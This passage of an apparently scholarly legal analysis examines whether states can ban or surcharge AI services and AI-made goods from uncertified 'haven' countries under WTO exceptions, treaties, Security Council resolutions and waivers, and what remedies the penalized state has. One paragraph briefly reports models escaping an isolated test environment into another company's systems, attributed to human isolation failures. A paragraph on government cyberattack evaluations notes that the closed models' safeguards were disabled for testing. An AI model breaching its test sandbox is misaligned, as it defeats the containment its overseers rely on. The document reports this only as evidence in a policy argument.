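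If the host state's own intelligence service carried out the attacks on the hospitals, the market state would have a strong case. If a third country's government was responsible, the market state could rely on an emergency with that country, since the Hong Kong panel accepted that an emergency need not involve the complainant. It would have to explain how penalizing the host state protected it from the attackers. If ordinary criminals were responsible, it would have to show that the host state's refusal to help had badly damaged relations between the two states.

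Under the 2019 test, repeated attacks on hospitals and electricity could plausibly amount to "heightened tension or crisis", especially if the two states had expelled each other's diplomats. The attacks also clearly involve law and public order. The 2022 test would be harder to meet because it requires a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. If the two governments still cooperated on most matters, a panel might treat the attacks as a serious crime problem but not an emergency in international relations.

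The market state could easily explain its security interest in keeping hospitals and the power grid running. *Data flows and national security* identifies three main arguments a state could make under the services exception: protection from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, protection from cyber espionage, and access to data needed to prevent terrorism. But Garg (2024) notes in *The National Security Exception in International Trade and Cybersecurity* that security exceptions have historically protected against traditional attacks. Garg compares four newer versions of the exception to find the one best suited to cyberthreats, though the market state would have to rely on the older wording in the GATS.

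The measure must then be a plausible way to protect these interests. Measure A would cut off attackers inside the market state and remove the firm's service from domestic computer networks. It would not stop attackers who used the model from abroad, but the market state does not have to prove that its ban works well. The security exception also has a major advantage over the general exceptions. The host state could not defeat the defence by proposing Measure D as a milder alternative, because the 2019 panel left the defending state to decide what is necessary.

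Measure B is plausible as protection from cyberattacks for robots that connect to a hospital's network, but less so for robots in an isolated warehouse. The wider ban would be very hard to explain this way when applied to a wooden chair designed with the host state's model.

Measure C is also hard to justify, because a customer who pays the surcharge still exposes its network to the same model. The market state could describe the surcharge as economic pressure on the host state to act against the attackers. The 2019 panel did not decide whether such pressure counts as protecting security.

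### If the host state shelters a project that others fear

Now suppose that a laboratory in the host state is trying to build AI far more capable than humans, and that the host state refuses to allow any inspections. Many governments publicly call the project a grave threat. The United Nations General Assembly passes a resolution against it, and dozens of countries impose sanctions.

This is the market state's strongest case under the 2019 test, because the panel relied on General Assembly resolutions and foreign sanctions to find an emergency in relations between Russia and Ukraine. The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. The host state therefore could not defeat the claim merely by showing that no treaty prohibited the project.

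Public alarm might still not be enough, since the Hong Kong panel accepted that several governments were highly concerned but still found no emergency. What governments did would be better evidence. If they broke off relations with the host state, the situation might meet even the 2022 definition. If they put their forces on alert or openly considered sabotaging the laboratory, it would also begin to resemble the "latent armed conflict" in the 2019 definition. But if they condemned the laboratory while diplomacy and most trade continued as usual, the host state could cite the Hong Kong ruling in its favour.

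The market state could explain its security interest by pointing to a recent accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including poor isolation, not intent on the models' part. The incident supports the argument that a laboratory can endanger people elsewhere even if nobody there means to attack them. It also gives the market state a reason to care whether anyone inspects the laboratory's safeguards.

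Measure A is too broad for this emergency because it bans AI services from every uncertified country. A translation service in another uncertified country, for example, has no apparent connection with the laboratory. A panel could find the ban on such services as remote from this emergency as Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster was from the emergency it invoked.

The market state would have a stronger case if it penalized only the host state. The firm that makes warehouse software could still object that it has nothing to do with the laboratory. The market state could reply that it is trying to make the host government admit inspectors, and that losing export income gives that government a reason to agree. A panel as lenient as the one in 2019 might accept this argument, but only if it agreed that economic pressure can protect security. The ban would be easier to defend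 if the laboratory itself sold the banned service, because the ban would then reduce the project's funding.

### Commercial motives, exemptions and sales at home

If ministers promote Measure A as a way to help domestic AI companies, the host state would argue that they have relabelled a trade interest as a security interest, which the 2019 panel called a "glaring example" of abuse. Mixed motives do not necessarily rule out the exception, since the same panel accepted that Russia was partly responding to Ukraine's trade agreement with the EU.

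The domestic law behind a measure can also be evidence of its purpose. Russia adopted its 2016 restrictions under a 2006 law on economic responses to foreign acts that threatened its interests and security. The WTO panel took this as evidence that Russia was responding to such a threat. The market state's defence would be more credible if it acted under a security law and on its security agencies' advice than if it added the ban to a bill subsidising domestic AI.

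Exemptions for allies are easier to defend here than under the general exceptions, because the security exception has no separate rule against arbitrary discrimination. If the emergency concerns the host state, sparing an uncertified ally makes sense. But if the market state argues that any unsupervised frontier model could endanger its power grid, it would struggle to explain why it still buys one from an ally that has no AI regulator. It would struggle even more if the ally's companies could resell the host state's model.

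Domestic sales of equally capable models would weaken the defence more. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested whether the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 could carry out an attack on a simulated corporate network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, and they were American, so they might well come from a certified country. The host state could cite results like these to argue that the market state permits models more dangerous than the one it bans.

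The market state could reply that the evaluators had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary customers can do. It could also base its defence on control instead of capability. If attackers misuse a model from a certified country, a regulator there can order the developer to close their accounts or strengthen its safeguards. In the host state, no regulator would do this. (This is almost the opposite of the usual complaint about Chinese apps, which is that the home government has too much power over the company.)

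The market state does not have to stop all trade with the host state. The 2019 panel found Russia's restrictions plausible even though some trade continued across the Ukrainian border. But the remaining trade should not expose the market state to the same danger. If domestic cloud companies could still sell access to the firm's published model, the host state could argue that the ban mainly protected them from competition.

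## Could an AI treaty, the United Nations or the WTO authorize the penalty?

Under both the general exceptions and the security exception, the market state imposes the penalty first and defends it later. Its legal position would be stronger if a treaty, the United Nations or the WTO had authorized the penalty in advance.

Against a haven outside the WTO, the market state needs such authority only to ban goods from WTO members that contain the haven's AI.

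| Source of authority | Against a WTO member that never joined the AI treaty | Against a WTO member that joined the treaty and broke it | Against another WTO member's goods containing AI from a state outside the WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI treaty itself | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, and only if that member joined the treaty |
| Countermeasures | No, unless it broke some other rule | Doubtful before a WTO panel | No, unless that member also broke a rule |
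| Binding Security Council resolution | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers such goods |
| WTO waiver or interpretation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers such goods |

### What an AI treaty can change

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. If one state has joined both and the other only one, the treaty they share governs their relations. The market state and the host state share the WTO agreements but not the AI treaty. Even if 150 countries agreed among themselves to ban the host state's AI, the host state would keep its WTO rights against each one that belongs to the WTO.

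The market state could therefore have conflicting duties, because the stronger version of the certification plan would require it to impose the ban, while WTO law might forbid the ban. Complying with one treaty would not excuse breaching the other.

If two states have joined both treaties, however, Article 30 provides that the later treaty prevails between them where the two conflict. Article 41 also lets some of a treaty's parties modify it among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit the change, other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. A clause allowing members of the AI treaty to ban AI from a member that seriously breaks the treaty's rules could plausibly meet these conditions, since it would affect only states that had accepted it.

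A WTO panel might still refuse to apply the clause. In *Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015), Peru defended an import duty by pointing to a free trade agreement in which Guatemala had accepted that Peru could keep the duty. The Appellate Body held that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and an AI treaty would not fall under any of those provisions.

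The members of an AI treaty might instead promise not to take such disputes to the WTO. In the Peruvian case, the Appellate Body accepted that a state can give up its right to complain if it does so clearly. But it suggested that a state can do this only to settle a specific dispute, so a general promise made years in advance may not be binding.

In a 1996 report quoted in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), WTO members said that parties to an environmental treaty who disagree over trade measures taken under it "should consider trying" to use the treaty's own procedures first. That wording does not prevent them from taking the dispute to a WTO panel.

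The AI treaty could also discourage a treaty-breaker from filing a WTO complaint. For example, its members might agree that a state that challenges an authorized penalty loses access to shared safety research. This would not change what a panel decides if the state complained anyway.

### Countermeasures and Mexico's soft drink tax

General international law allows a state injured by another state's breach to press that state to comply by suspending an obligation it owes that state. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must end when the breach does.

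A country that never joined the AI treaty cannot have broken it, so its refusal to regulate gives other states no grounds for countermeasures. The country might still break a different rule. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* notes that the principle of non-intervention applies to AI policies meant to undermine another state's security. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A host state that knowingly sheltered people attacking foreign hospitals might violate that duty even if it had never signed an AI treaty. Merely letting a firm train a model without a licence would fall well short of a violation.

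*Mexico – Soft Drinks* is the closest case on whether a WTO panel would accept a trade penalty against a state that joined the AI treaty and then broke it. Mexico claimed that the United States had denied Mexican sugar the market access promised in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and had then blocked a NAFTA panel by refusing to appoint panelists. Mexico responded with a 20% tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar, which affected American corn syrup. When the United States complained to the WTO, Mexico relied on the general exception for measures necessary "to secure compliance with laws or regulations". It argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the tax was meant to make the United States comply.

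The WTO Appellate Body's *Mexico* (2006) rejected this defence. It held that "laws or regulations" means rules in the domestic legal system of the state that invokes the exception, not another state's treaty obligations. Mexico's reading would also have let governments punish alleged breaches of WTO law on their own judgement, without using the WTO's procedures for authorizing retaliation. Panels would have had to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, and the Appellate Body found no basis in the WTO's dispute rules for them to "adjudicate non-WTO disputes". Mexico settled with the United States in July 2006 and agreed to remove the tax.

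The market state therefore could not use this exception to enforce the host state's promises under an AI treaty. It could write the treaty's rules into its own law, since the Appellate Body accepted that treaty rules count under the exception once they are part of a state's domestic law. But that law would have to comply with WTO rules, which is also the difficulty with the market state's licensing requirement.

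Mexico made its argument within a WTO exception, so the case did not squarely decide whether a state can defend a trade penalty directly as a countermeasure under general international law. A state could reasonably argue that it can, because WTO rules expressly replace unilateral retaliation only for breaches of WTO law, and states do not normally give up a general right by silence. West Germany made a similar argument under the GATT in the 1970s, after it closed its ports to Icelandic fish in a dispute over fishing rights. Iceland disagreed, and no other government took a position on the legal question.

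A panel would probably reject the argument if it first had to decide whether the host state had broken the AI treaty. *Soda Pop!* (2006), a trade-law blog's first reaction to the Mexican case, read the ruling too broadly in concluding that panels can never apply non-WTO law. The Appellate Body noted that no NAFTA panel had yet decided the underlying dispute and that nobody had used NAFTA's exclusion clause, under which choosing one forum for a dispute could rule out the other. It took no position on whether a WTO panel could have heard the case if either fact had been different.

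The drafters of an AI treaty could take advantage of that uncertainty by creating a tribunal to decide whether a member has broken the rules and making it the only forum for disputes over penalties. If the tribunal had already ruled against the host state, a WTO panel would not have to judge the breach itself, though the panel might still refuse to apply the ruling.

### A binding Security Council resolution

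Article XXI(c) of the GATT and Article XIV *bis*(1)(c) of the GATS protect actions that a state takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain international peace and security. A market state relying on either clause would not have to prove a military, nuclear or emergency ground. According to Shang and Du, no government had invoked either clause before a panel as of 2021.

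The UN Security Council is the clearest source of such an obligation. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order UN members to cut some or all economic relations with a country. Article 25 of the Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties. A resolution ordering every state to refuse the host state's AI would therefore protect the market state even if the host state had not joined an AI treaty.

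The UN Security Council has ordered import bans before. In 2017 it prohibited imports of North Korean coal, iron and seafood. North Korea is not a WTO member, but Sierra Leone was one in 2000, when the Council banned imports of its rough diamonds except those with a government certificate.

The wording of a resolution would matter because the Council normally creates an obligation when it "decides" that states shall do something, while a recommendation creates none. The market state would also have to stay within the resolution's scope. If the Council ordered states to stop dealing with one dangerous laboratory, the market state would struggle to justify a ban on translation software from every uncertified country as compliance with that order. A General Assembly resolution could help to prove an emergency, but Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, so this clause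 would not cover a penalty based on one.

A resolution would be difficult to get because it needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council therefore could not act against a haven that is a permanent member or that a permanent member is determined to protect. The United States and China might also hesitate to let the Council restrict a technology in which they lead. The most realistic target is a small state without a powerful ally, and even then the Council would have to agree that the state's AI threatened international peace. A laboratory trying to build superintelligence while refusing inspections would be a more plausible threat than a firm selling an unlicensed model that has not been linked to any harm.

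### Do human rights obligations suffice?

Shang and Du argue for a much wider reading, under which the market state might not need the Security Council. Article 55 of the Charter commits the United Nations to promoting human rights to create the stability that peaceful relations require, and they infer that protecting rights helps maintain international peace. They find the required obligation partly in the preamble of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which refers to states' duty under the Charter to promote respect for those rights. They also read "in pursuance of" as "trying to attain", which requires a much looser connection than "necessary" does. Their main example is proposed EU controls on exports of surveillance technology to China and Hong Kong.

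States do have a Charter duty concerning human rights. In Article 56, UN members pledge to act jointly and separately, in cooperation with the organisation, to achieve the aims in Article 55, which also include higher living standards and full employment. If pursuing any of these aims counted as maintaining peace and security, a government could ban imports to protect jobs and claim the same exception. Shang and Du suggest that the duty of good faith might prevent abuse, but a government that sincerely wanted to protect jobs could satisfy that duty.

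The text also favours a narrower reading. The Charter uses the phrase "the maintenance of international peace and security" for the Security Council's main responsibility, while Articles 55 and 56 are in a separate chapter on economic and social cooperation. A general duty to promote human rights does not require a state to ban another country's products, as a Security Council order can.

Even if a panel accepted the wider reading, that reading would apply more naturally to a government that uses AI to track an ethnic minority than to one that doesn't regulate AI developers. The host-state firm sells software to ordinary businesses, so the market state would need evidence that the model, or the host state's failure to regulate it, threatened human rights.

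### Asking WTO members for permission

WTO members can waive one another's obligations. Under Article IX:3 of the agreement that established the WTO, a waiver requires exceptional circumstances and the support of three quarters of the members, or 125 votes. Because the threshold counts all members, not only those voting, 42 members could defeat a waiver by abstaining or staying away. The decision must set conditions and an end date, and members must review the waiver every year if it lasts more than one year.

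A waiver for Measure A would have to cover the GATS duties on most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment. Measure B would need a waiver of the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule and its prohibition of import bans. The advantage over an AI treaty is that a waiver would bind the host state even if that state voted against it, because it accepted the WTO's rules when it joined, including the power of other members to grant waivers.

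In practice, members try to decide by consensus, meaning that no member present at the meeting formally objects. A 1995 decision of the General Council allows a vote on a waiver if consensus fails, but members are very reluctant to vote. The host state could therefore probably block the waiver by objecting. In its March 2026 reform paper, the United States complained of a similar problem with agreements among smaller groups of members, saying that efforts to persuade "a few holdout Members" to stop blocking them had failed.

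That paper proposes letting a group of countries apply an agreement among themselves for, say, five years before asking to bring it into the WTO. Countries could test an AI agreement this way, but it would not bind a haven that stays out.

Urgency does not guarantee a quick decision either. In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, India and South Africa asked for a broad waiver of intellectual property rules. Members adopted a much narrower decision, on vaccine patents, in June 2022.

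An authoritative interpretation needs the same majority, and the WTO council responsible for the treaty must first recommend it. The American proposal would make the whole security exception self-judging, but members could adopt a narrower interpretation, for example that an emergency in international relations can arise when a state builds superintelligence and refuses inspection. Such an interpretation would help the market state against any WTO member.

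It would be risky for members to go much further and declare every missing certificate an emergency, because opponents could call that a disguised amendment. They could make the same objection to the American proposal. A formal amendment would probably not help against the haven, because amendments that change members' rights generally bind only the members that accept them.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

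The best precedent for a waiver is the one for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds sold by rebel movements out of the legal market. Each shipment of rough diamonds needs a government certificate, and participating countries may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. This resembles Measure B because even a careful mining company cannot export rough diamonds to participants if its government has not joined. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo, a WTO member that could not account for the origin of its diamond exports, and readmitted it in 2007.

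The diamond scheme's participants sought a WTO waiver because of the most-favoured-nation rule, according to the jewellery trade magazine JCK. WTO members adopted the waiver in May 2003, covering countries in the scheme and any other member that gave notice that it wanted to apply the rules. They granted it for legal certainty and left open whether an exception would have excused the diamond rules anyway. The certified countries could likewise seek an AI waiver for legal certainty without conceding that their penalties were otherwise unlawful.

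WTO members have had to renew the waiver repeatedly. In 2011 it covered the EU and 19 other members and was due to expire at the end of 2012, according to the European Commission (2011). A WTO (2020) list of waivers shows that members agreed in July 2018 to extend it again, to the end of 2024. The waiver was also useful to the EU outside disputes, since an entry in the WTO's database of trade restrictions lists it as the justification for the EU's diamond controls.

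The diamond scheme had political advantages that an AI scheme would probably lack. According to the European Union regulation on the scheme, the negotiations included countries representing practically all international trade in rough diamonds, and the UN General Assembly welcomed the result. The scheme's main targets were rebel movements, which have no seat at the WTO. An AI haven would have a government that benefits from the trade and can object to the waiver there.

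The AI waiver would also have to cover a less clearly defined product. A customs officer can check that a parcel of diamonds has a certificate, but a robot may have no marking that shows which country's AI it contains. The waiver would have to specify whether the ban covered only the robot's control software or also the tools used to design it. Other members would have good reason to insist on this, because a ban that included design tools could affect almost anything they export.

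### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it without a WTO waiver. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required the parties to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Later amendments added more chemicals. A country that joined the Protocol but not a later amendment can count as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers.

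The negotiators considered the GATT while drafting these rules. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), they provisionally concluded that the exception for life and health would permit discrimination against non-parties if it was not arbitrary or unjustifiable. They thought the exception for exhaustible natural resources might also apply. Several experts believed that there would be no discrimination if the Protocol exempted non-parties that could show they followed its rules.

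Article 4 exempts a non-party from the trade bans if it submits data and a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the control measures. In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* provisionally extended this treatment to non-parties that notified their compliance and submitted supporting information by March 31, 1993. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a separate decision on Colombia.

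An AI treaty could copy this exemption by letting a country obtain a certificate without joining. The penalty would depend on what the country did about AI, not on whether it had signed the treaty. The exemption would not protect the host state in the invented case, because its firm trained the model without the required licence. But it would make the market state's ban easier to defend under the chapeau of the general exceptions. Compliance would be harder to check than under the Protocol, where a country can report how many tonnes of a chemical it produces, imports and exports. An AI haven would have to let outsiders examine how well its regulator supervises developers.

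The Protocol also shows how hard it can be to ban products because of how they were made. The parties agreed to ban imports of refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed goods from non-parties if the goods contained the main controlled chemicals. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. The OECD explains that this could have covered a huge range of products, from electronics to frozen food. Technical experts found that detecting traces would be very expensive in some cases and impossible in others, including electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993, UNEP's *Decision V/17* recorded the parties' conclusion that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage. The wider version of Measure B, which covers even the wooden chair, has the same problem.

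No state had brought a formal dispute over the Protocol's trade bans by 1997, according to the OECD, and no WTO challenge appears to have followed. That does not prove the bans were lawful, because the few countries that might have complained had little trade to lose, could seek an exemption, and could join the Protocol, which paid developing countries' agreed costs of compliance. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 countries outside it had a combined population of about 120 million and included no significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. Every UN member has since joined.

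Another test could come in 2033, when parties to the 2016 Kigali Amendment are due to start banning trade in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, with countries that have not accepted it. A WTO member outside the amendment could then challenge the ban before a panel, which nobody did with the earlier bans.

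## What could the penalized state do if it won?

Even if a panel finds that Measure A violates the GATS and that no exception excuses it, the panel's report does not bind the market state until WTO members adopt it.

Adoption was designed to be almost automatic. The Dispute Settlement Body, which consists of all WTO members, adopts a report within 60 days of its circulation unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the GATT before 1995, the losing state alone could veto adoption. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (Howse 2026) notes that many observers saw the end of that veto as what distinguished trade law from the rest of international law. Apart from unanimous rejection, the only way to stop adoption is to appeal.

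### Appeal into the void

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that WTO members do not adopt a report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, but the United States had been blocking new appointments, and the terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019. The losing state can now once again block a report indefinitely by appealing it.

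The United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for the 100th time in September 2026 (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). It did so for the 102nd time on November 24, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 WTO members. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. The United States says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

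Other governments have used the vacancy too. Naidu counts more than thirty reports appealed into the void, over half of them by developing countries, including India, Indonesia and Morocco. Brazil has proposed that members make a political commitment to stop these appeals, and in October 2026 members discussed how to make panel reports final. Members have not reached agreement on either idea.

An unadopted panel report can still be useful in negotiations. In July 2026 a panel issued its report on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. The two governments have repeatedly asked members to delay considering it while they look for a settlement, most recently until December 17. The host state could offer the market state a similar pause. The offer would be much more attractive if the market state disliked being seen to appeal into the void.

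### Which market states have accepted binding appeals?

In 2020, some WTO members created a substitute appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration, which the WTO's dispute rules already allow. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Their award binds the parties without a vote on adoption, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

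Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU and its member states make up 28 of the 62. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), the participants' joint statement from March, lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the other participants at that time. It does not list the United States, India, South Korea or Türkiye.

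If the market state is the EU, Japan or Canada, the host state can therefore get a binding result, provided it has also joined the arrangement. It can join after the dispute starts, as long as the panel has not yet sent the parties its interim report. A market state that withdraws remains bound in cases already under way. A government that hopes to host unregulated AI developers should probably join early anyway, since membership has little downside until it loses a case of its own.

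The host state would need a special agreement with the United States to arbitrate an appeal. Türkiye, which has never joined the MPIA, agreed to a one-off appeal arbitration with the EU in 2022, in a dispute over medicines. But a government that regards its ban as a security measure has little reason to sign such an agreement.

### Retaliation

A binding ruling requires the market state to bring Measure A into line with the GATS. The market state gets a reasonable period to do this, up to 18 months according to Howse. If it does nothing, the two governments can negotiate compensation, usually lower trade barriers on something else. If they cannot agree, the host state may ask for permission to retaliate by suspending obligations it owes the market state, such as limits on its own tariffs.

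The retaliation may not exceed the trade the host state is losing, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount. Past losses normally don't count, so a market state that kept its ban for four years of litigation and then lifted it would owe nothing for those years, even if the host-state firm had gone bankrupt.

This system favours large economies. American exporters complain to their government if the EU raises tariffs on their goods, but they barely notice if a small state does the same, and that state's own consumers pay more. Naidu cites the African Group's complaint that the means of enforcement are "skewed against" smaller members, and names China as one of the very few developing countries able to retaliate effectively. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting winners sell their retaliation rights to bigger countries, but members never adopted the proposal.

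The host state also cannot lawfully retaliate over a panel report that the market state has appealed to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, because there is no binding ruling to enforce. The EU in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 passed laws allowing them to retaliate in that situation. It is doubtful that WTO law permits this, and the threat works mainly because their markets are large.

### What Antigua won

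Antigua's case over American gambling laws ended while the Appellate Body still functioned, so Antigua had a binding ruling. The remaining dispute was over how much it could retaliate.

Antigua put its losses at $3.443 billion a year, assuming the United States should have opened its entire market for remote gambling. The United States put them at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, about 0.6% of the claim. Most of them reasoned that the United States had lost only because of its apparent exemption for horse racing, so it could have complied by letting Antiguan firms take bets on horses. They therefore counted only the trade Antigua had lost in bets on horses.

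The host state could win a similarly small award. Suppose Measure A has a good safety defence and fails only because the market state let an uncertified ally keep selling translation software. Arbitrators who followed the same approach would count only the host-state firm's lost sales of translation software, not its losses from the model's other uses. The market state might find that award easy to bear.

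Antigua depends on American goods and services, so it could not sensibly retaliate against them. The arbitrators instead allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights (Crawford 2014, *The Online Gambling Conflict*). The Dispute Settlement Body formally authorized this in January 2013, according to Infojustice. Antigua could then have let local businesses copy American films or software without paying, up to $21 million a year.

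Antigua has not done so. It chose to seek a settlement instead and had received no money, the Jamaica Observer (2025) reports. In 2018 its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, put the total loss at $315 million, more than a quarter of the country's annual output, and said that no American offer had reached even one per cent of the damage. The United States answered that Antigua had made "extreme demands". By January 2025, an adviser to Antigua's prime minister thought a settlement might take "another generation". The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*).

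The WTO gave Antigua permission to withhold $21 million a year in benefits from the United States, and the United States is right that the rules do not require a cash payment. Reports often describe the sum as a debt, and Palmedo writes that the WTO ordered the United States to pay it every year. Antigua's allies can only keep raising the matter. During a WTO review of American trade policy, a representative of several eastern Caribbean states again called on the United States to comply, according to Antigua News Room's *OECS calls for US to comply with WTO panel ruling*.

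Suspending intellectual property rights might suit an AI haven better than it suited Antigua. Developers want books, films and software to train on, and the host state could let them use the market state's works without a licence. That would hurt firms with political influence in the market state and make the haven more attractive. But the permission would be capped at the value of the lost trade, and the value of training data is hard to measure. Other copyright treaties might still protect the works. Suspending the rights would also confirm the host state's reputation as a place where AI firms escape the rules, and investors with patents might stay away.

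### A complaint against a lawful measure

If the security exception covers the ban, the host state can still bring a non-violation complaint, arguing that the ban took away a benefit it could reasonably have expected, even though the ban broke no rule. The rationale is that governments exchange trade concessions, and a lawful measure can still upset the bargain.

For goods, the panel in *Japan – Film* (1998) held that a complainant must show that a government applied a measure, that a trade agreement gave the complainant a benefit, and that the measure nullified or impaired that benefit. The complainant must also give a detailed justification, and it cannot complain of a measure it should have anticipated when it negotiated the concession. The United States failed to prove its case against Japanese measures that it said kept out Kodak film.

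In a non-violation claim against Measure B, the host state would rely on the market state's tariff promise on robots. For Measures A and C, the GATS limits such claims to benefits the host state expected under a specific commitment, such as a promise to open data processing. The loss of most-favoured-nation treatment alone would not be enough. If the market state never promised to open the sector, the host state would have no non-violation claim over services.

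The hardest issue would be what the host state should have expected. It could argue that nobody negotiating over data processing in 1994 foresaw a ban on AI from uncertified countries. The market state would answer that the security exception was in the same treaty, so every member knew that security measures might reduce its trade. If a panel accepted that answer in full, no non-violation complaint against a security measure could succeed. A panel could more sensibly ask whether this kind of measure was foreseeable. In *EC – Asbestos*, the panel allowed a non-violation claim against a health measure but set a heavier burden of proof, which Canada did not meet. A panel might treat a security measure the same way.

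Even a successful complaint would not end the ban. Because the market state has broken no rule, the WTO's dispute rules expressly say that it need not withdraw the measure. The panel instead recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which can include compensation. Compensation would probably mean better access for some of the host state's other exports, which would not help the AI firm. If the two governments cannot agree, the host state's remaining option is again retaliation.

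Nicaragua tried this route after the United States imposed a trade embargo on it in 1985. The GATT panel had no mandate to judge the American security claim, so it considered whether Nicaragua had a non-violation case. It declined to propose a ruling, partly because permission to suspend trade obligations would have been useless to a country whose trade with the United States had already stopped. The host state would be better placed, since the four measures leave most of its trade with the market state intact. But the market state could also block adoption of this kind of report by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

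### Compensation in place of litigation

Some proposals would make compensation the normal response to security measures. Under the Biden administration's 2024 proposal, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, other members would help a state that brought a non-violation complaint to define an appropriate "rebalancing". In 2019, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu, two trade-law scholars, proposed a faster version modelled on the rules for safeguards. A government that restricted imports for security reasons would offer compensation immediately, and its trading partners could rebalance if the offer was too low.

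This approach has considerable merit. Panels would no longer have to decide whether a superintelligence project amounts to an emergency. A government with a real fear could keep its ban, while one that was only protecting domestic firms would have to provide compensation.

The main objection is that rich states could buy their way out of their obligations. For the United States, $21 million a year is trivial, but a poor market state that feared the same model just as much might be unable to afford the ban. Naidu similarly warns that the current American proposal for a self-judging exception would create a "zone of immunity" for members with enough geopolitical weight to use it. Rebalancing would at least make those members pay for that immunity, but they would pay too little if the amount depended on a small state's power to retaliate.

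The certification plan is supposed to make lax regulation expensive for an AI haven, but if the market state owed compensation, it would in effect pay the haven back for some of the trade the haven lost by refusing to regulate. That may be acceptable if the ban is meant only to protect customers at home, but it undermines a ban meant as economic pressure.

### Firms and states outside the WTO

A haven outside the WTO could apply to join, but accession takes years, and existing members can demand concessions first, which might well include AI oversight. In the meantime, the haven would depend on whatever bilateral agreements it had signed.

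A host state that has a regional or bilateral trade agreement with the market state could bring its case under that agreement. Panels under many of these agreements issue final reports, so the market state could not block the result by appealing to an Appellate Body. But newer agreements, such as the USMCA, often have wider security exceptions, so the host state might lose.

The AI firm itself could use an investment treaty, since many such treaties let foreign investors claim damages directly from a government. Unlike WTO retaliation, damages can cover past losses, and courts in most countries will enforce an award against the losing state's commercial assets. But the firm normally needs an investment in the market state's territory. A subsidiary with a data centre there would probably qualify, while selling subscriptions from a computer in the host state probably would not.

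Huawei brought an investment-treaty claim in 2022, after Sweden excluded its equipment from 5G networks. A tribunal can accept a security defence for only part of a measure, as one did in an earlier case against India. India had cancelled a satellite spectrum contract with the company Devas, whose foreign shareholders sued. In 2016 the tribunal accepted the defence for the share of the spectrum reserved mainly for military needs and held India liable for the rest. A tribunal might likewise excuse a ban on the host state's model in power stations but not in law firms.

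Governments have since narrowed many of these treaties. India overhauled its own between 2015 and 2017, and under its 2015 model text, tribunals cannot review decisions made on security grounds. India is still concluding new treaties, including its first since the overhaul with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026)). The firm would have to check the security clause in the particular treaty before paying for a claim.

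It could also sue in the market state's own courts, though usually under domestic law, since American and EU courts seldom let firms rely on WTO rules directly. In 2021 an American judge suspended investment restrictions on the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi because the government's evidence was weak, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned.

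### Does WTO law still constrain anyone?

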